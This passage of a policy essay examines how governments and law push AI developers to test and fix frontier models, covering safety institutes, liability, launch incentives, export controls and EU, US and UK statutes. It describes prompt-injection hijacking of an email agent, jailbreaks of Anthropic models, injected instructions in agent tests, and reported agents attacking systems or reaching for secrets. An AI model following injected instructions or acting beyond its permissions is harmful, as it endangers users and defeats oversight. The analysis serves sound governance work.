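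Executive Order 14409 also has a protective clause. According to the Federal Register text, the order creates no right "enforceable at law or in equity" against the government "or any other person". The clause stops a victim from suing a developer for staying out of the voluntary scheme. It also stops a participating developer from using the order to sue if the NSA keeps its model for longer than 30 days, though the developer might have a claim under a separate confidentiality agreement.

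Officials might threaten a company to get something the law doesn't require. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the National Rifle Association alleged that New York's financial regulator had pressed insurers to drop it because of its support for gun rights, hinting that she would go easier on those that cooperated. The Supreme Court unanimously held that this, if true, violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Officials can criticise and try to persuade, but they can't threaten punishment to suppress views they dislike.

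*Vullo* would protect an AI developer only in some circumstances. If CAISI reported a flaw and urged a delay, that would be persuasion, especially since CAISI can't punish anyone. If an official threatened to cancel a company's contracts unless it stopped criticising the president's AI policy, the decision would apply fairly directly. If the official made the same threat to get a dangerous flaw fixed, the company would have to argue that the flaw was a pretext, or that releasing a model is a form of speech, which courts haven't settled.

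Tom's Hardware reported in May 2026 that two lawsuits were pending in a related dispute over the Pentagon's decision to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and that a judge had criticised the label.

British courts also restrain officials who use a power for the wrong purpose, though Britain has no equivalent of the First Amendment. In *Congreve v Home Office* (1976), thousands of people had renewed their television licences early to avoid a price rise, and the Home Office threatened to revoke the licences unless they paid the difference. The Court of Appeal held the threat unlawful. If a minister threatened to use an unrelated power against a developer for ignoring AISI, the developer would probably cite this case.

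### Shipping after a warning

Suppose a company sells an AI agent that reads its users' email and carries out tasks for them. On 1 February 2027, a safety institute reports that hidden text on a web page took control of the agent in 150 of 500 tests. The engineers need two weeks to fix the flaw. The company launches on 8 February without the fix and advertises the agent as "independently tested".

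On 20 February, criminals use the flaw to break into a private clinic in Leeds that runs the agent, and the clinic loses £2 million of business while its systems are down. A patient suffers a severe reaction to a drug because staff can't see her allergy record. The criminals also hijack a Leeds man's agent, delete his family photographs and steal £8,000 from his savings.

Under English law, negligence readily covers the patient's physical injury, but she has to establish that the developer owed a duty to someone it had never dealt with. The developer would blame the criminals and perhaps the clinic, which should have backed up its records. If she overcomes these objections, the warning makes carelessness much easier to prove. She then has to show that the repair would probably have stopped the attack. She should succeed if it would have blocked 80% of such attacks. If it would have blocked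 only 40%, she is likely to lose altogether, because English courts don't normally award 40% of the damages for a 40% chance that the injury would have been avoided.

The clinic has lost only money, so its best claim is under its contract with the developer, which may limit what it can recover. The man can turn to section 46 of the Consumer Rights Act 2015, which requires a trader that supplies digital content to repair or pay for damage the content does to a consumer's device or other digital content, if reasonable care would have prevented it. That could cover the photographs if a court treats the agent as digital content and not as a service. He would try to recover the savings under his contract or from his bank.

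**US law.** If the same events happened in California, the patient could sue for negligence and also argue that the agent's design was defective. The repaired version, only two weeks away, would be strong evidence that a safer design was feasible. She could also seek punitive damages, but would need clear and convincing evidence that the company consciously disregarded people's safety. In federal court, she generally couldn't use a repair made after the attack to prove negligence. That rule would not exclude the institute's report, which came before the attack.

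The clinic would again depend mainly on its contract. The man might have agreed to private arbitration when he signed up. That agreement wouldn't bind the FTC or the state's attorney general, and they would be interested in the words "independently tested", which were true but left out that the agent had failed.

If the clinic were in Munich, the patient could rely on Germany's version of the EU's new product liability rules. She wouldn't need to prove carelessness, and the developer couldn't reduce its liability by blaming the criminals. If the technical evidence made her case excessively difficult to prove, the court could presume that the agent was defective or that the defect caused her injury, as long as this was likely. If the developer was based outside the EU, she could also sue the company that imported the agent.

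The man could claim for the photographs, because the directive covers the destruction of data that people don't use for professional purposes. It doesn't cover stolen savings, and it gives no rights to companies, so the clinic would have to rely on its contract or on ordinary German law.

In each country, the claimants would first need to get the institute's report. The developer would have a copy, and courts can usually order a company to hand over relevant documents. But if the report described classified tests, the government might object on national security grounds, and a judge could keep the best evidence of the warning out of the case.

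## What makes developers comply, and what lets them refuse?

A developer can legally refuse to let AISI or CAISI test its model, and by refusing it also avoids having a written warning on file. Even so, most of the leading American developers have let one or both institutes test at least some of their models before release. They have their own reasons for doing so, but those reasons weaken when a launch is close and a rival isn't delaying its own.

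### What a developer gains from government testing

Government evaluators can draw on a state's classified knowledge of which weapons and attacks work, which a company can't get by hiring virologists and hackers. Even without classified information, they can find flaws the company missed, as CAISI did with ChatGPT Agent. Working with them does take some of the company's own resources. Anthropic promised in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) to assign technical staff to work beside government evaluators and to set aside a significant amount of computing power for them.

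A developer that lets the institutes test its models has more than its own tests to cite when its safety record is criticized. When the US government restricted Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the US government, AISI and private testers had helped it attack the model's safeguards for thousands of hours before launch, and that none of them had found a universal jailbreak.

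Governments are also large customers. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the administration was considering a plan to require the Pentagon to test the AI models that federal, state and local governments use. Under such a plan, a company that wanted to sell to those governments would have to accept the tests.

But officials can use contracts for purposes that have little to do with testing. LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access* reported that the government put Anthropic on a supply-chain blacklist after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Other developers might now doubt that good test results would protect their own contracts.

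Companies that cooperate may get a say in future rules, as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did when they commented on a draft of the White House's testing framework. Anthropic is also drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft asks four things about a jailbreak:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it works for
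- how little effort an attacker needs to use it
- how easily someone could learn of it

Under the draft, a jailbreak scores low on the first criterion if weaker models can already do what it unlocks. Anthropic had just defended itself over Fable 5 with that argument. The argument may well be right, but this shows why a developer would want to take part when governments and companies choose the criteria.

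Cooperation might also make a law seem unnecessary. The British government said in 2024 that it would legislate only if it was not confident that companies would carry out voluntary measures effectively, so companies share an interest in keeping ministers confident. Fear of regulation doesn't explain every company's conduct, though. Anthropic has called for "strong regulation" that applies equally to all frontier developers, which makes sense for a company that worries about being the only one to hold back.

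### What a developer loses by waiting

Delay costs money and holds back a product that customers want. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that the company launched the model with a very broad filter on biology questions and refined the filter afterwards. Waiting until the safeguards were much better would have delayed general access by weeks or months. The choice was arguably cautious, since an overly broad filter errs on the side of refusing, but it meant that biologists had some harmless questions refused.

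Trade secrets are another reason to refuse. The law firm Slaughter and May noted in *Biden makes new deal with leading AI companies* that companies were already withholding some information about their models on grounds of competition and safety when they made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. Evaluators often want a version of the model with its safeguards removed, which is also the version a thief would most want, and each extra organisation that holds it is another place from which it could leak.

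Competition between developers makes both problems worse. Suppose two companies have similar models ready, and an institute has found a serious weakness in both models. Sales over the next few months will total £200 million. If the companies launch together, each gets £100 million, but if one launches first, it gets £140 million and the other gets £60 million. Waiting to repair and retest its model costs a company £10 million. Launching with the weakness costs it £30 million on average, in lawsuits, emergency repairs and lost customers.

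| | B waits | B launches now |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | A gets £90m, B gets £90m | A gets £50m, B gets £110m |
| **A launches now** | A gets £110m, B gets £50m | A gets £70m, B gets £70m |

Whatever B does, A makes £20 million more by launching now. If B waits, launching gets A £110 million instead of £90 million, and if B launches, it gets A £70 million instead of £50 million. B is in the same position, so both launch and get £70 million each, although they would have got £90 million each if both had waited. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The public has a stronger interest in waiting than either company has, because the table leaves out the harm to everyone else.

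If both companies must wait, each gets £90 million and neither has to trust the other. A penalty of more than £20 million for launching early would have the same effect. So would a government contract worth more than £20 million to each company that waited. Voluntary testing can therefore work without a law if the rewards are large enough.

Whether companies wait also depends on how much they gain by launching first. If the first to launch took only £15 million in sales from the other, instead of £40 million, each company would do better to wait, whatever the other did.

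A rule that covers only some competitors may fail. Suppose a third company, outside the rule, launches immediately and takes £40 million of sales from each of A and B while they wait. A and B would then make £50 million each, less than the £70 million they could have made by launching. American companies make a similar argument about Chinese developers when they oppose mandatory reviews.

Developers release several models a year, so one might wait this time in the hope that a rival will wait next time. That only works if it can see what the rival did. The British government has not said who has given AISI early access, and CAISI no longer publishes its research, so a developer that waits can't easily tell whether its rivals are doing the same.

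### Promises that depend on rivals

Until February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company will handle dangerous capabilities, included a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February, dropped that pledge. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), under the new version Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

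In the example above, a company with a long lead could wait without losing sales, but a company level with its rival would lose £40 million. Anthropic's condition follows the same logic. It also has a safety rationale, because a careful developer that stops alone may only let a less careful one take the lead. But companies in a close race are also the most tempted to skimp on safety, and the new policy relaxes the pledge in that situation.

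The change is also in tension with Anthropic's promise at Seoul to withhold a model that was too risky, because that promise made no exception for a competitor's progress. Anthropic also added regular risk reports and safety roadmaps to its policy, so outsiders may learn more about its risks even though its commitment to stop is weaker.

Rivals can get around the problem by making the same promise at the same time. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord with President Trump. They agreed to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the work. Because the six signed together, none has to pay for an audit while the other five avoid it.

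The accord is voluntary and carries no legal penalty, and published accounts of it mention no duty to wait for a government test. Companies A and B could sign it and still launch now. The accord would affect their choice only if a bad audit hurt them, for example because customers or investors learned of it. Such harm is less likely because each company's own board committee will review compliance.

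### Who gave access, and when

From the start, AISI had trouble getting access to models. In April 2024, five months after the Bletchley summit, Politico reported that several leading companies, including OpenAI and Meta, had not let the institute test their newest models before release. Google DeepMind had come closest to doing so. Meta's head of global affairs, Nick Clegg, objected to companies having to satisfy a different tester in every country.

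Access improved later that year, when Anthropic and OpenAI gave both institutes new models to test before release. But in 2025 a dispute arose over whether Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had been tested early enough. Google made the model available to the public on 25 March, calling it experimental, but published the model's first safety document about three weeks later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking the Seoul commitments, in a letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that outside bodies including AISI had tested the model, though according to TIME, AISI got it only after the March release.

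The Seoul text doesn't require governments to test every model before launch, so late access alone was not a clear breach. But the companies had also promised to be open about their safety work, and the public was already using the model while waiting for Google's account of the risks, so calling the release experimental did little for safety.

The American institute's position looked much stronger in May 2026, when CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to those it had with OpenAI and Anthropic. But Rozen, Acharya and Shakil noted in *Trump adm to ask US AI firms to voluntarily submit models* that details of the new agreements later disappeared from the Commerce Department's website. This makes the agreements harder for outsiders to follow, though it doesn't show that they ended.

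### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

A month later, the US government showed that it could punish a developer without a law on AI testing. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners, for cyber defence.

On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring it to get a licence before any foreign national could use either model, even inside the United States. The rule covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including American users, whom the order did not cover.

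National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* described this as the first known time the United States had applied export controls to a specific frontier model for national security reasons. Export controls normally govern goods, software and technical information that cross a border. Reddie, a public policy researcher at Berkeley, objected in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026) that the model had stayed on servers in the United States and only access to its abilities had crossed the border. It is unsettled whether existing rules cover that kind of access.

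The trigger was information from Amazon, not a failed government test. Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards, and the company's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told officials. Anthropic said the method got the model to identify some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. When Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, every model it tested could produce the exploit.

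The administration took a much more serious view. According to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, officials believed the workaround opened up the full cyber abilities of the more powerful Mythos 5. A senior official said Anthropic had not taken the request to fix the problem seriously enough. A source close to the company replied that it had never refused to fix anything, and that officials gave no details in their first call but asked the company to take the model down within 90 minutes.

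Outsiders can't settle who was right about the phone calls. On the technical question, Anthropic has published more evidence, since it named the models it compared, but it also had a lot of money at stake. Anthropic says CAISI tested the safeguards from before and after the incident and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong", but the public has only the company's account of CAISI's opinion. If that account is accurate, the government's evaluators thought highly of the safeguards that had led their colleagues to restrict the model.

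Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, though the classifier also interrupts more harmless coding work. The government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed in return to tell the government about malicious activity, to search for security risks and act on them, and to contribute to standards for later models. It also promised designated agencies earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards.

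The order also affected OpenAI, which agreed in the same month to release GPT-5.6 first to partners the administration had approved. Ghaffary and Eastland, in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*, reported that it did so under government pressure. OpenAI complied but warned that such oversight "should not become the long-term default", according to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026).

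So the threat of government action can make a developer delay a wide release, and it can do so faster than years of voluntary commitments did. It is less clear whether the threat encourages testing. In the two-company example, a £25 million penalty makes waiting worthwhile only if it falls on companies that launch early and not on those that wait. Anthropic had let both governments test its safeguards before launch and still lost both products for more than two weeks. A rival might conclude that testing would do little to protect it, and that it should respond quickly when the government calls and stay on good terms with the White House.

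Officials could reply that they were punishing a slow response to a warning. That is a reasonable aim, but a company can only learn from the punishment if it knows what response would have been enough, and the Commerce Department's letter gave no details of the security concern. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress in July that other agencies had not formally reviewed the decision and that the law didn't require them to. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* predicted that such interventions would become more frequent as models grew more powerful.

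### Washington asks to go first

American pressure can also make a developer refuse a test. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without giving it to AISI. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* described this as the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of pre-release testing. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had received the model.

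On 24 September Politico reported a likely reason. The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. A senior American official told Politico that the government wanted to secure US systems before partners got the models. Asked why, the official said it was "because they're American companies" and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

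The policy may be newer than the official suggested. AISI helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the June launch and GPT-6 Astra before its release in September. The official's statement could still be true if American testers received both models first. But Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*, which carried Bloomberg's report, called the request a change of policy.

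Neither company said publicly whether it would comply. Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, and OpenAI to Bloomberg. Politico wrote that Anthropic appeared to have gone along with the request so far. When it announced Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had said it was working with the US government to give more domestic and international partners access as quickly as possible.

The British government avoided a public argument, saying that AISI continued to work closely with Washington and both companies. De Zoete stressed that the institute still had early access to some of the most capable models, and wrote that its "trusted relationships" let it test models that represented "industry-wide capability jumps", according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. This falls short of claiming access to every important model.

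Since then AISI has tested at least one newer OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, and published the results on 1 December, so American developers have not stopped cooperating with it altogether. The published results don't show whether American testers had access first or how long AISI had to wait.

Even a short wait could leave AISI too little time to test a model before launch. Suppose a developer makes a model available for testing 30 days before launch, and American evaluators have exclusive access for the first 25. AISI would have five days left, but its lightest round of testing takes one to two weeks. It could finish after the launch, but any serious flaw it found would already be in the public version.

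The American government has a reasonable case for getting first access to a model that can break into its networks. Sharing the model with an allied institute at the same time would add some risk of a leak, but it would give the developer a second team of testers with different methods. In simulations of unrequested attacks by GPT-6 Astra, AISI found a weakness that OpenAI's own tests had missed. A delay of a few weeks could have pushed that discovery past the release date.

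When British and American requests conflict, an American company has good reason to follow Washington's. The United States can offer larger contracts than Britain can, and it had taken Anthropic's best models off the market three months earlier. Britain can offer expert testing but has no statute that would let it punish a refusal.

### Models outside the agreements

Some developers have no agreement with either institute, and their governments may not want them to have one. When such a developer publishes a model's weights, an institute can download and test the model without the developer's permission. CAISI did this with models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, running them on its own computers. NIST published the results in September 2025.

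When CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models in the test. CAISI also hid malicious instructions in the material that AI agents were working on. Agents built on the DeepSeek model were on average 12 times more likely to follow those instructions than agents built on the American models.

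Part of CAISI's job is to promote American AI, so it is not a neutral judge of Chinese competitors. But anyone can download the DeepSeek models it tested and repeat the tests, which makes those findings easier to check than CAISI's secret results on American models.

CAISI evaluated DeepSeek's models after their release, when people around the world already had copies. It could warn American companies and agencies about the risks of using the models, but it had no agreement under which DeepSeek would fix the weaknesses.

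The same problem limits what the government can achieve by restricting an American model. In June 2026, Anthropic found that several models could reproduce the Fable 5 exploit, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Fable 5 was offline at the time, but the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic didn't stop anyone from using Kimi for the same task.

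## What changes where a statute requires testing or mitigation?

A statute can bind developers that have no agreement with a safety institute, including foreign ones that want to sell in the country. The European Union's AI Act is the strictest law of this kind. It requires developers of the most powerful models to test them and reduce serious risks, and the European Commission can order a model off the market. California and New York mainly require large developers to publish a safety plan and follow it. Illinois adds independent audits from 2028. Britain has no such law, but in October 2026 the government proposed adding a clause on AI to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Parliament had not passed the bill by the end of November.

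A developer doesn't need a government's permission to launch a model in the EU, California or New York. What it must do instead varies a good deal:

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Proposed UK clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Must the developer test?** | Yes, with state-of-the-art methods | Yes, in the way its own published framework describes | Much as in California | Perhaps, if later regulations require it |
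| **Must it mitigate before release?** | It must mitigate serious risks, and signatories to the Code of Practice promise to do so before release | Only as far as its own framework promises | Much as in California | The government has announced no such duty |
| **Who checks?** | The Commission's AI Office, which can test the model or appoint experts to do so | Mainly the developer, though the attorney general can sue | Mainly the developer, with a new state office and the attorney general | The government, mainly after an incident |
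| **Can the government stop the release?** | It can restrict, withdraw or recall a model | Not under this law | Not under this law | The government has announced no such power |
| **What is the maximum penalty?** | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Depends on the final bill and later regulations |

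### The European duty to reduce risk

The AI Act's toughest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", meaning their advanced abilities could cause serious harm across the EU. The law presumes that a model is in this group if training it took more than 10^25 calculations. A developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can add a model that took less computing but is just as capable. Covering such models was one of the problems the British government left open in 2024.

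Article 55 requires the developer of such a model to evaluate it, including by attacking it to find weaknesses. The developer must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and protect the model against theft and tampering. These duties cover downloadable models as well as closed ones, whereas the White House's framework reportedly leaves out downloadable models.

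Article 55 does not specify how low a risk must be before release. The detail is in the Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must show the Commission that it meets its duties in another adequate way.

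### When is the remaining risk acceptable?

The Code's safety chapter requires a signatory to look for systemic risks and always to consider four: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of people, loss of control over the model, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For each risk, the signatory must define measurable levels and decide in advance which are acceptable. It must test the model, compare the results with those levels, and release the model only if it judges the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must add mitigations, restrict the release or hold the model back, and assess the risks again.

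This resembles what companies promised at Seoul, and the company still chooses the acceptable level of risk. But the Code adds a safety margin for uncertainty. Suppose a developer will accept a safeguard failure rate of 2%, and 5 of 500 test attacks succeed. The measured rate is 1%, but the exact 95% confidence interval extends to about 2.3%. A developer applying this margin would improve the safeguard or run more tests before launching.

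The developer must also send a report on the risks, the tests and its reasons for going ahead to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report is due by the time the model goes on sale, though in some cases the developer can send an interim version and complete it up to 15 business days later. The AI Office might therefore read about a serious weakness on the day customers get the model.

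Under the Code, a signatory should also have qualified independent evaluators test the model, unless the model is at least as safe as one already assessed or the company has searched properly and found nobody suitable. Presumably either a government institute such as AISI or a private testing company could do this work. The signatory doesn't have to choose the institute, and the evaluators can't veto the release.

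### What the Commission can order

The Commission can start by requesting documents. If they don't show whether a developer has complied, or if the AI Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 lets the office evaluate the model. It can demand access through the developer's programming interface or by other means, including source code, and it can appoint independent experts to run the tests. An official scientific panel can prompt an investigation by alerting the office to a specific risk.

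If AISI published evidence that a model sold in Europe attacked computers without being asked, the panel could cite it in an alert. But under Article 93, the Commission could require mitigations only if its own evaluation had raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. The article also allows the Commission to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

Article 93 uses the word "request" for these measures, but the Commission can fine a developer that refuses. It can also talk to the developer before making a request, and if the developer offers to fix the risk, the Commission can make that offer legally binding. AISI and CAISI often get a similar offer at the end of their tests but cannot enforce it.

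The maximum fine under Article 101 is 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the percentage applies once turnover passes €500 million. A company with €20 billion in turnover could be fined €600 million. In the earlier example of two rivals deciding whether to wait, a penalty of more than £20 million made waiting worthwhile, and a 3% fine reaches that level at a turnover of about £670 million. This assumes a company that breaks the rules is certain to pay the maximum. If it thought the chance was one in ten, its turnover would have to be about £6.7 billion for the threat to have the same effect.

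The Commission gained these powers on 2 August 2026. In the Code's first year, it had said it would be lenient with signatories still putting their promises into practice. Developers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Before it can fine a developer, the Commission must present its preliminary findings and let the developer respond, so even a quick case could take many months. It is too early to tell whether the threat of a fine makes developers fix more problems.

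Regulation may slow access to new models. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI that found developers delayed or withheld 11% of model releases in the EU and 7% in Britain, compared with the United States. Smith blames regulatory friction. Some of the EU's delays may well be due to the AI Act, but Britain had no law on frontier models, so something else must explain its 7%, possibly data protection law or American companies launching at home first.

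### California: following a published plan

SB 53, California's law on frontier models, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, ten times the EU threshold, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The Commission can add a model below the EU threshold because of its capabilities, but SB 53 contains no equivalent power.

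A large developer must write, publish, and comply with a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. A risk is catastrophic if it could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The law lists the kinds of incident that count, such as a model helping an expert-level attempt at a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

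With each new model, the company publishes a summary of its risk assessments and of how much outside evaluators were involved. The summary could include a result from CAISI or AISI, but the company doesn't have to ask either institute for a test. The company also regularly sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from its internal use of models. Those summaries could cover models that a test just before launch would miss.

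The law requires a company to follow its own plan but sets no minimum level of safety that the plan must reach. Suppose two companies each find that a safeguard against helping with a pathogen fails in 8% of attempts. Company A's plan rules out release above 5%, while Company B's allows it up to 10%. If both launch, only A has broken the law, although the public faces the same danger from each. A company's lawyers might therefore reasonably advise it to commit to less in its next plan.

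A company can also change its plan. If the change is material, it has to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. This rule would have allowed Anthropic's change in February 2026, when it openly dropped its pledge to pause from its Responsible Scaling Policy. Publication puts some pressure on companies, since customers and journalists can ask Company B why it tolerates twice Company A's failure rate. A court can also judge whether a company followed its own rule much more easily than whether a model was safe enough.

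A developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls also counts if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents injured nobody when they attacked Hugging Face, so whether that attack was reportable would depend on how the attorney general read the deception category. Signatories to the EU Code promise to report serious cybersecurity breaches involving their models within five days, even if nobody is injured.

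### A safety duty that legislators dropped

Legislators in California and New York first tried to go further. SB 1047, which California's legislature passed in 2024, would have barred a developer from releasing a covered model if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or enable critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, arguing among other things that a law based on a model's size and cost could give the public a false sense of security. SB 53 instead requires developers to publish and follow a framework.

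New York's RAISE Act changed in a similar way. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 also prohibited releases that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing on amendments that removed the prohibition and brought the bill close to SB 53. The amendments also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation, and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. When the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, large developers will have to publish and follow a framework, as in California, and report safety incidents within 72 hours. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them.

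Under the earlier versions, Companies A and B would have been in the same position. A court would have asked whether releasing a model with an 8% failure rate was reasonable, and B's generous limit would have been no defence. A warning from a safety institute would have been important evidence, for the same reason it could help in a negligence claim. The drawback is that B could not have known in advance what rate a court would accept. The AI Act falls in between, because companies set the limit but a regulator can challenge it.

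The remaining penalties are too small to change many launch decisions. In the two-company example, launching early was worth £20 million more than waiting, while California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. A state could allege several violations over one release, and a public lawsuit would cost the company more than the penalty. Even so, a developer thinking only about money would often do better to launch.

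### Private auditors

Illinois's SB 315 gives private auditors the checking role that a regulator has in Europe, with independent audits starting in 2028. An auditor is well placed to answer questions that a safety institute can't, such as whether a company ran the tests it promised or whether an executive overruled the safety team, because the answers are in the company's emails and internal records, which AISI has no right to see.

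An auditor would usually lack the classified knowledge available to government evaluators. It could confirm that a company followed its procedure for testing chemical risks without being able to tell whether the test was any good. Audits and government tests therefore aren't good substitutes for each other.

Auditors also have an awkward relationship with the companies that pay them. In the United States, accounting firms largely policed themselves until Enron collapsed and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, was disgraced. Congress then created a public board in 2002 to inspect the auditors of listed companies.

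Two Californian bills, in their 2025 forms, proposed state oversight of those who audit or certify AI. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency, which would publish a list of them and take reports of misconduct. SB 813 would have had the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models, and given certified developers some protection against injury lawsuits. That protection would reward developers for submitting to checks, which the voluntary system does only weakly. It would also make the quality of certification very important, since a careless certifier could weaken an injured person's claim.

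### Can Washington override the states?

Developers that operate nationally dislike having to follow a different law in each state, and President Trump has taken their side. In December 2025 he signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to identify burdensome ones. He also threatened some states with the loss of federal broadband money and asked his advisers to draft a law that would override conflicting state rules.

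An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself. The state laws stay enforceable unless Congress overrides them by statute or a court strikes them down, for example because they conflict with federal law or place an excessive burden on trade between states. Congress had already considered an override, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill.

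A federal law that replaced state laws with a stronger national requirement could make testing more consistent. A federal law that only cancelled them would leave federal officials with voluntary agreements and general powers such as export controls.

### Britain's proposed clause

Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill was originally about the companies that keep services such as hospitals, power and water running. In February 2026 the Conservative MP Ben Spencer proposed an amendment on AI, which appears in TheyWorkForYou's record of the committee debate, *Clause 15* (2026). The amendment would have required a company reporting a cyber incident to state whether a machine-learning system had failed in a way its sector had not seen before, even if the company had prevented the harm. The minister replied that the bill was technology-agnostic and pointed to AISI's work.

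The government's position had shifted somewhat by the autumn. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a written statement to Parliament on 12 October, Narayan (2026) said ministers were considering how the bill could protect essential services against AI cyberattacks and loss of control. Ministers were also interested in near misses, which was close to what Spencer had asked for. Narayan also told developers not to release systems they could not control. In *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, Woollacott (2026) reported that the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, objected that the plans placed no obligation on developers.

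A week later, on 19 October, the government tabled its amendment. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the amendment was meant to help the government learn how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent a repeat. Consultation with industry and more detailed regulations would follow, so much of the clause's practical effect will depend on rules that ministers have not yet written.

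Commentators disagree about how much power the clause would grant. According to Smith, the government could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, require them to test their models, and impose sanctions if they refused. Miller, in *Cyber security*, an opinion article for LBC, described a much narrower power to gather information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent. Smith wants less regulation, while Miller, whose company monitors AI agents, thinks the clause doesn't go far enough.

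Both descriptions may be fair, since a power to investigate an incident could include ordering a test of the model involved, even if its developer is in California. The difference is whether ministers could act before anything had gone wrong. On Miller's account, they would first need an incident, so if AISI found a dangerous flaw a month before launch, the clause would not help it get the flaw fixed.

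Smith also argues that a developer could become a "critical supplier" if an energy company or data centre used its model. Under the bill as introduced, regulators can give that label to a company that directly supplies the provider of an essential service, if a failure of the supplier's systems could seriously disrupt the economy or daily life. A developer that runs a model for a power company could plausibly qualify, but it is harder to see how it would if the power company had downloaded the model. The developer might not know the company was using it, and would have no system whose failure could cut off the service.

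The government's explanation of the clause in Parliament was not very reassuring. When Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked for an example of what it would capture, the minister said he might have to write to her, according to Miller. Parliament also had little time to examine the clause. UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, a list of the bill's stages, shows MPs had finished their main work on 16 June, four months before the clause existed. Smith expected the Lords debate on 26 October to be the only real chance for scrutiny. MPs did debate the change in November, but by then the bill was nearly finished.

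The bill remained weak on near misses, which companies would report voluntarily, if at all. Miller described an agent at his own company that tried to fetch secrets from its live systems before the company's defences blocked it. Because the attempt failed, there was no incident that the bill would require the company to report. Without such reports, the government would lose evidence that AISI could use to learn how often the behaviour it sees in simulations occurs in real use.

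### What the bill leaves to negotiation

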